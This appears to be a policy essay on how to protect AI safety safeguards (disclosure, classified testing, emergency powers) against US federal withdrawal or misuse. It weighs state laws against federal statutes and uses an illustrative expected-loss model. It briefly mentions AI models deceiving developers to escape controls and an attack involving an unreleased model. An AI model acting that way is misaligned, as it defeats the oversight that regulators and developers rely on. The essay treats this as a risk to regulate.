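At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That month Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

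The Commission finished the code despite the administration's opposition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer and Meta refused, so most of the leading American developers joined. They had their own reason to sign, since the code offers a recognized way to show compliance with rules they have to follow anyway.

The threats then grew more specific. In August 2025 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on countries that had digital taxes or platform regulations, and to limit their access to American chips. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face restrictions in retaliation, including the French AI developer Mistral. These threats were mostly about digital taxes, social media and competition law, but the US government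 could use tariffs against foreign AI rules in the same way.

This kind of pressure can work quickly. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has a much larger market and has given up less. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but many European companies had asked for a delay too, so American pressure was not the only reason. The delay did not cover the rules for frontier models, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them in August 2026 as planned.

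Washington may get further by pressing the developers. The reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from British testers needed no negotiation with Britain. Officials could similarly encourage companies to release their newest models in Europe late or not at all. The AI Act wouldn't cover a model that isn't on the European market, although a model that escaped its developer's control could still do damage in Europe. Developers would probably resist because they would lose European sales.

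The United States could also use export controls to make it illegal for a developer to cooperate. If the European Commission demanded a model's source code, the Commerce Department could send the developer a letter requiring a licence to export the code to Brussels. The developer would then have to choose between a large European fine and American penalties that can include prison. The EU could respond by restricting the model's sale, but its inspectors still wouldn't have seen the code.

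## How to divide effort when national policy may be reversed

A foundation choosing grants, or a legislator with time for one serious bill, can prepare for a change in national policy in two ways. They can build a substitute in advance, such as a state disclosure law, so that some protection remains if the federal government withdraws. They can also make the national function harder to abandon, for example by getting Congress to write it into law. Money and expert attention are scarce, so it matters which approach they use for each safeguard.

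### Withdrawal and misuse

A national government may stop performing a function. President Trump revoked the order that required developers to report large training runs, and the Commerce Department's testing centre stopped publishing its research. When this happens, a state or foreign government can sometimes take over.

Officials may also keep a power and use it badly, or use it to punish a company. Anthropic's supporters made that complaint about the Fable 5 export order, and two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had retaliated against the company. A substitute is little help against such abuse, because an American developer must obey an export letter whatever California's disclosure law requires. Court review, clear standards and time limits are better protection. A second tester helps with honest mistakes, since British testers could catch something that American testers had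 missed.

The remedies can conflict. A statute that stops a president from closing a federal office also preserves the office for a president who wants to use it against a critic. Anyone who entrenches a power should therefore try to limit it in the same bill.

### An illustrative model

Let p be the chance that the national government withdraws a safeguard, and V the value of that safeguard. A substitute could replace a share s of the value, but there is a chance q that Washington blocks it. The expected loss is then:

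p × V × (1 − s(1 − q))

The substitute delivers s(1 − q) on average, because it works only if nobody blocks it. The numbers below are invented only to show how the parts interact.

Suppose each safeguard is worth 100 and has a 50% chance of being withdrawn (p = 0.5). Without a substitute, the expected loss is 50. States can replace 80% of a disclosure law's value (s = 0.8), and the federal government has a 30% chance of stopping them (q = 0.3), so the expected loss falls to 22. An outside body could replace only 20% of the value of classified testing (s = 0.2), and the federal government has a 50% chance of blocking it (q = 0.5), so the expected loss falls only to 45.

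A funder also has to consider costs and compare substitutes with entrenchment, which lowers p, the chance of withdrawal. In the next table, we assume that a statute with secure funding would cut p from 50% to 40%.

| Project | Expected loss before and after | Loss avoided | Cost | Loss avoided per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | 50 → 22 | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Statute and funding for federal classified testing | 50 → 40 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
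| Statute for federal disclosure, where state laws already exist | 22 → 17.6 | 4.4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Outside body for classified testing | 50 → 45 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

On these numbers, the money should go first to state disclosure laws and then to a statute for federal testing. But if the chance of the federal government blocking the state laws rose from 30% to 80%, they would avoid a loss of only 8, or 2 per unit of cost, and would be no better than the testing statute.

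The order also changes if classified testing matters much more than disclosure. The statute comes first once testing is worth more than 350, with disclosure still at 100. The outside testing body still ranks last among the ways to protect testing, because higher stakes multiply the value of each by the same factor. A grave risk is therefore a reason to protect the national function, but does not by itself justify building a poor substitute.

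Changing p does not change the order, as long as a statute always removes the same proportion of the risk. This helps because people disagree about p more than about almost anything else here.

The chance of blocking, q, is harder to set aside. An administration hostile enough to abandon a safeguard may also attack the states that take it up, so q should be the chance of blocking after a withdrawal, which may be higher than it is now. There is little evidence for estimating it. Colorado rewrote its AI law while two lawsuits against the law were pending, so a state can lose a safeguard without losing in court. Broadband Breakfast reports that Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, even though the technology trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it.

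The model also doesn't account for timing. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so its law could not replace any of the value of a federal audit eliminated in 2027.

### Spending on substitutes

Disclosure and whistleblower protection are best suited to state work, because states already have the legal authority and need little secret information. Improving existing laws would take the least effort. California could widen its definition of a reportable incident, and a funder could pay for lawyers to represent employees who have lost their jobs. More states could pass the same text, so that it would matter less if one state weakened or repealed its law. European rules add a different kind of protection, because Congress cannot preempt them.

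Audits need more preparation. Keith reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a December 1 panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Such a standard would remain in place after a change of president, and a state without AI specialists could cite it in law. But these standards often take around three years to write, and companies help write them, so state officials would need to check that the result was demanding enough.

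### Making federal functions harder to abandon

For classified testing, most of the effort should go into the federal programme. Bullock argues that if AI comes to threaten national security seriously, the federal government will have to handle the complex regulation, and that no government can build the necessary expertise in days or even months. He wants it to start now, even under a Commerce Secretary who has signalled scepticism about AI safety. Even if officials used a new statute poorly at first, the legal framework would remain for their successors, or for the same officials if events changed their minds.

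A president can quickly revoke an executive order. Repealing a statute requires an act of Congress, but a president may still be able to stop most of the work the statute requires. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 and funded it through the Federal Reserve, outside the yearly budget, but in February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop nearly all work. Lawsuits delayed mass dismissals, but a judge cannot easily make an unwilling agency do its job well. The table therefore assumes that a statute removes only a fifth of the risk.

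Several other measures would help a statute work:

- Money that stays available for several years spares a testing programme from a yearly budget fight. Fees from developers help too, though they don't fully solve the problem if Congress still has to approve the spending.
- Career scientists are harder to dismiss than political appointees, and they remember how the tests work. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make officials who influence policy easier to fire, so a testing office should keep its technical jobs clearly separate from policy.
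- Published criteria and a yearly count of the models tested would make a quiet withdrawal visible. While the White House framework stays secret, the NSA could test half as many models next year and nobody outside would know.

Congress also needs people who will notice AI incidents. Lau and colleagues report that in November, members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. It has more than two dozen members and plans to look into the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response, relying on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. The caucus has less power than a committee that can issue subpoenas, but because it includes both parties, it may survive the next change of majority.

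### Limits on misuse

The model so far includes only the loss from withdrawal. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that officials will misuse an emergency power, causing a loss of 100. The expected loss from misuse is 20, and state disclosure laws would do little to reduce it. A court review that halved the chance of misuse would reduce the expected loss by 10, so it would be worth having unless delays to genuine emergency orders added an expected loss of more than 10.

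The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act is a reasonable model for emergency orders. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Congress would receive every order. When Anthropic received its letter about Fable 5, the public and Congress had to guess at most of these details.

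Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want similar powers. Their outline for a SAFE AI Act includes "targeted emergency authority" and due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They haven't yet published bill text, so the strength of that due process is unknown. State emergency powers also need limits, since a governor or an attorney general can have a grudge against a company.

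### Partial measures

Some arrangements fall between a full substitute and a purely national programme. The three state frontier laws let an equivalent federal rule replace their incident rules. That spares companies from reporting twice and gives them less reason to lobby for preemption. But officials could stop enforcing the federal rule while it stays on the books. A state could write its law so that its own duty resumes automatically if the federal office loses its funding or stops publishing reports. Congress could do the same in a federal statute, so that preemption ends when the federal programme does. This would not disadvantage an administration that kept the programme running.

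States can also make their laws depend on one another. In 2013 and 2014 Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws for genetically modified food that would take effect only if enough other states did the same, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount. This means no state has to act alone, but the laws give no protection until enough others join, and Congress overrode state labelling laws in 2016 before that happened. For frontier AI, it would be better for state laws to take effect if the federal government withdrew its safeguards. States can pass identical laws without permission, but a formal compact that increased their power at federal expense would need the consent of Congress.

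Allied governments could do more of the testing. According to Bullock, the June draft of the Great American AI Act directed NIST and the Energy Department to form "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments on AI research and technical standards. Shared methods would be useful, but British testers also need access to the models, which they apparently lost for a time in September. It would help if developers promised in writing to give UK AISI access before each release, as would sharing some intelligence in advance. If these measures raised s for classified testing from 0.2 to 0.4 and cut q from 0.5 to 0.25, the expected loss would fall from 45 to 35. The allies would have to arrange this before any reversal, while American officials still wanted to help.

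### Whether state laws shape federal ones

The case for state work is stronger if it also improves the eventual federal law, and there is good evidence that state work has shaped the federal bills. Bullock says the June draft took some of its transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the texts and finds the same threshold of 10^26 operations, much the same public safety framework, and California's deadlines for reporting incidents.

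The sponsors then brought their proposal closer to the state laws. All three state laws cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. The sponsors' June draft left these incidents out, but the FRONTIER Act includes them and adopts the shorter reporting deadline that New York and Illinois use.

However, states influenced the bill's wording more than the motive for it. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led her to support the bill. Congress has enacted none of this legislation, so the evidence concerns only what federal bills say, not whether they pass.

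Older cases show how state action can help federal standards pass. In the late 1980s, many states were considering their own nutrition labels, and food manufacturers asked Congress for a single rule. The first Bush administration doubted that preemption was necessary, but accepted it after legislators wrote tough federal standards that states could enforce but not change, as Fu and Phillips-Robins describe. Carmakers first opposed California's emissions limits, then argued that California was a special case, and called for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania began considering rules too. In both cases, the pressure came from several states regulating, or seeming about to regulate, a product that companies sold nationally.

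Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, is putting the same pressure on AI companies by asking whether they would rather deal with the federal government or fifty states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). State legislators can also pursue their ideas in Congress by winning seats there. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a House seat in November and is proposing federal transparency rules, independently verified standards and whistleblower protection, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports.

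### Whether hedging provokes preemption

Opponents of state regulation cite state activity as a reason for preemption. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, warn that without federal action large Democratic states "will impose their will on the rest of the nation". When 260 state legislators and 40 attorneys general opposed the 2025 moratorium, Longe and Barkley (2025), in *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership*, accused them of "protecting turf" and treated their coordination as proof that Congress should step in.

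The kind of law a state passes seems to affect support for federal preemption. Bullock thinks Colorado's 2024 AI Act created considerable support for broad preemption before it took effect. According to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Colorado's own governor asked Congress to preempt laws like it. Colorado's law imposed extensive duties on many developers and on companies that used their systems, while SB 53 requires a handful of very large companies to publish their plans.

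Preemption proposals in Congress have also narrowed as states have passed more frontier laws, from the 2025 moratorium to Trahan's federal floor. Lobbying and elections explain much of this change, so the state laws may not have caused it, but they evidently did not prevent it. A state can further reduce the risk of preemption by keeping its frontier bill separate from disputes over discrimination or chatbots, where more companies have something to lose.

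### Whether state laws weaken the pressure for a federal one

*A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, by the policy writer Leicht, makes the best case against relying on state work. Leicht expects child safety and jobs to dominate AI politics, and groups focused on those issues have little reason to fight for frontier safety. Now that states have minimal transparency rules, he sees "very little natural convergence" between those issues and frontier safety. He therefore wanted safety advocates to trade some state laws for strong federal ones before the 2026 elections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had proposed such a trade in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, which offered federal transparency duties in exchange for a three-year bar on some kinds of state AI law.

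Bullock believes the opposite about incentives, that Congress will have less reason to negotiate a federal law later if it takes away the states' power first. Both views could be right, because state laws give companies a reason to want a federal rule but leave some safety advocates with less reason to give anything up to get one.

Events have partly contradicted Leicht's forecast. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and interest in frontier safety grew along with the other concerns. Since the elections, members of Congress have published two outlines that would set a federal floor, and Lieu says he is drafting another. Advocates who refused a deal in 2025 now seem likely to get better terms, if they get a law at all. Congress has still passed no such law, and Leicht may still be right that more prominent issues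 will crowd out frontier safety.

The model helps show when a trade is worthwhile. Suppose a federal disclosure law would be worth 100, with a 50% chance of being withdrawn, and state laws would be worth 80, with a 30% chance that the federal government blocks them. A federal law that replaced the state laws would have an expected value of 50, compared with 56 for the state laws alone. A federal floor that reliably protected the state laws would raise the expected value to 90, because the states would still provide 80 if the federal law were withdrawn.

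Leicht, however, thought putting SB 53 into federal law would not be enough, and suggested some form of testing before release. If testing raised the value of the federal law from 100 to 200, the law's expected value would be 100, and giving up the state laws for it would make sense. Advocates should therefore be willing to trade state disclosure laws for functions that states can't perform, but not for a federal copy of the same laws.

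### Scarce experts

Few people can test a frontier model well, and a state that hires some of them may take them from the federal centre. Fu and Phillips-Robins see this as a reason to gather expertise in one national body. Bullock adds that Illinois at its best has a small fraction of the capacity for this kind of regulation that Washington has at its worst.

Others think duplication is useful. Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, writes in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that "parallel beats serial, and independent bodies produce independent ideas." He would still have Congress set minimum standards for national security and existential risks. Schneier and Sanders, in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, want states to try different approaches so that Congress can learn from the results.

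Those who disagree are mostly talking about different functions. Courts can protect whistleblowers without hiring machine-learning engineers, and states can compare several disclosure rules at little cost. But fifty state testing laboratories would be wasteful, and most would be bad. States that want independent tests could jointly pay a university or nonprofit to run them.

Money is also a constraint. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with $100 million, according to Leicht. He argues that safety advocates can't match such funds in every race and shouldn't spend most of their money on defence. That is a reason to defend a few state laws properly, since supporting every state AI bill would leave less money for federal work.

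### False comfort

A state with a frontier AI law may have a developer's published plan and a confidential summary, but no way to find out whether the model can help make a biological weapon. The governor who signed the law can still tell voters that the state has dealt with dangerous AI, and they may believe it. Developers' plans can also be thin, even from a company like xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, often warns about existential risk, as Bullock notes.

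In the model, this mistake means using the value of s for disclosure when testing is the function that matters. Legislators could make the mistake less likely by requiring each state office to list every year the dangers it could not assess. The list would slightly embarrass state officials, but it would usefully show federal legislators what work is left for them.

Federal laws can also give false comfort. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican colleague two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a dangerous system shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model and began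 inside a test, so the bill might not have covered it.
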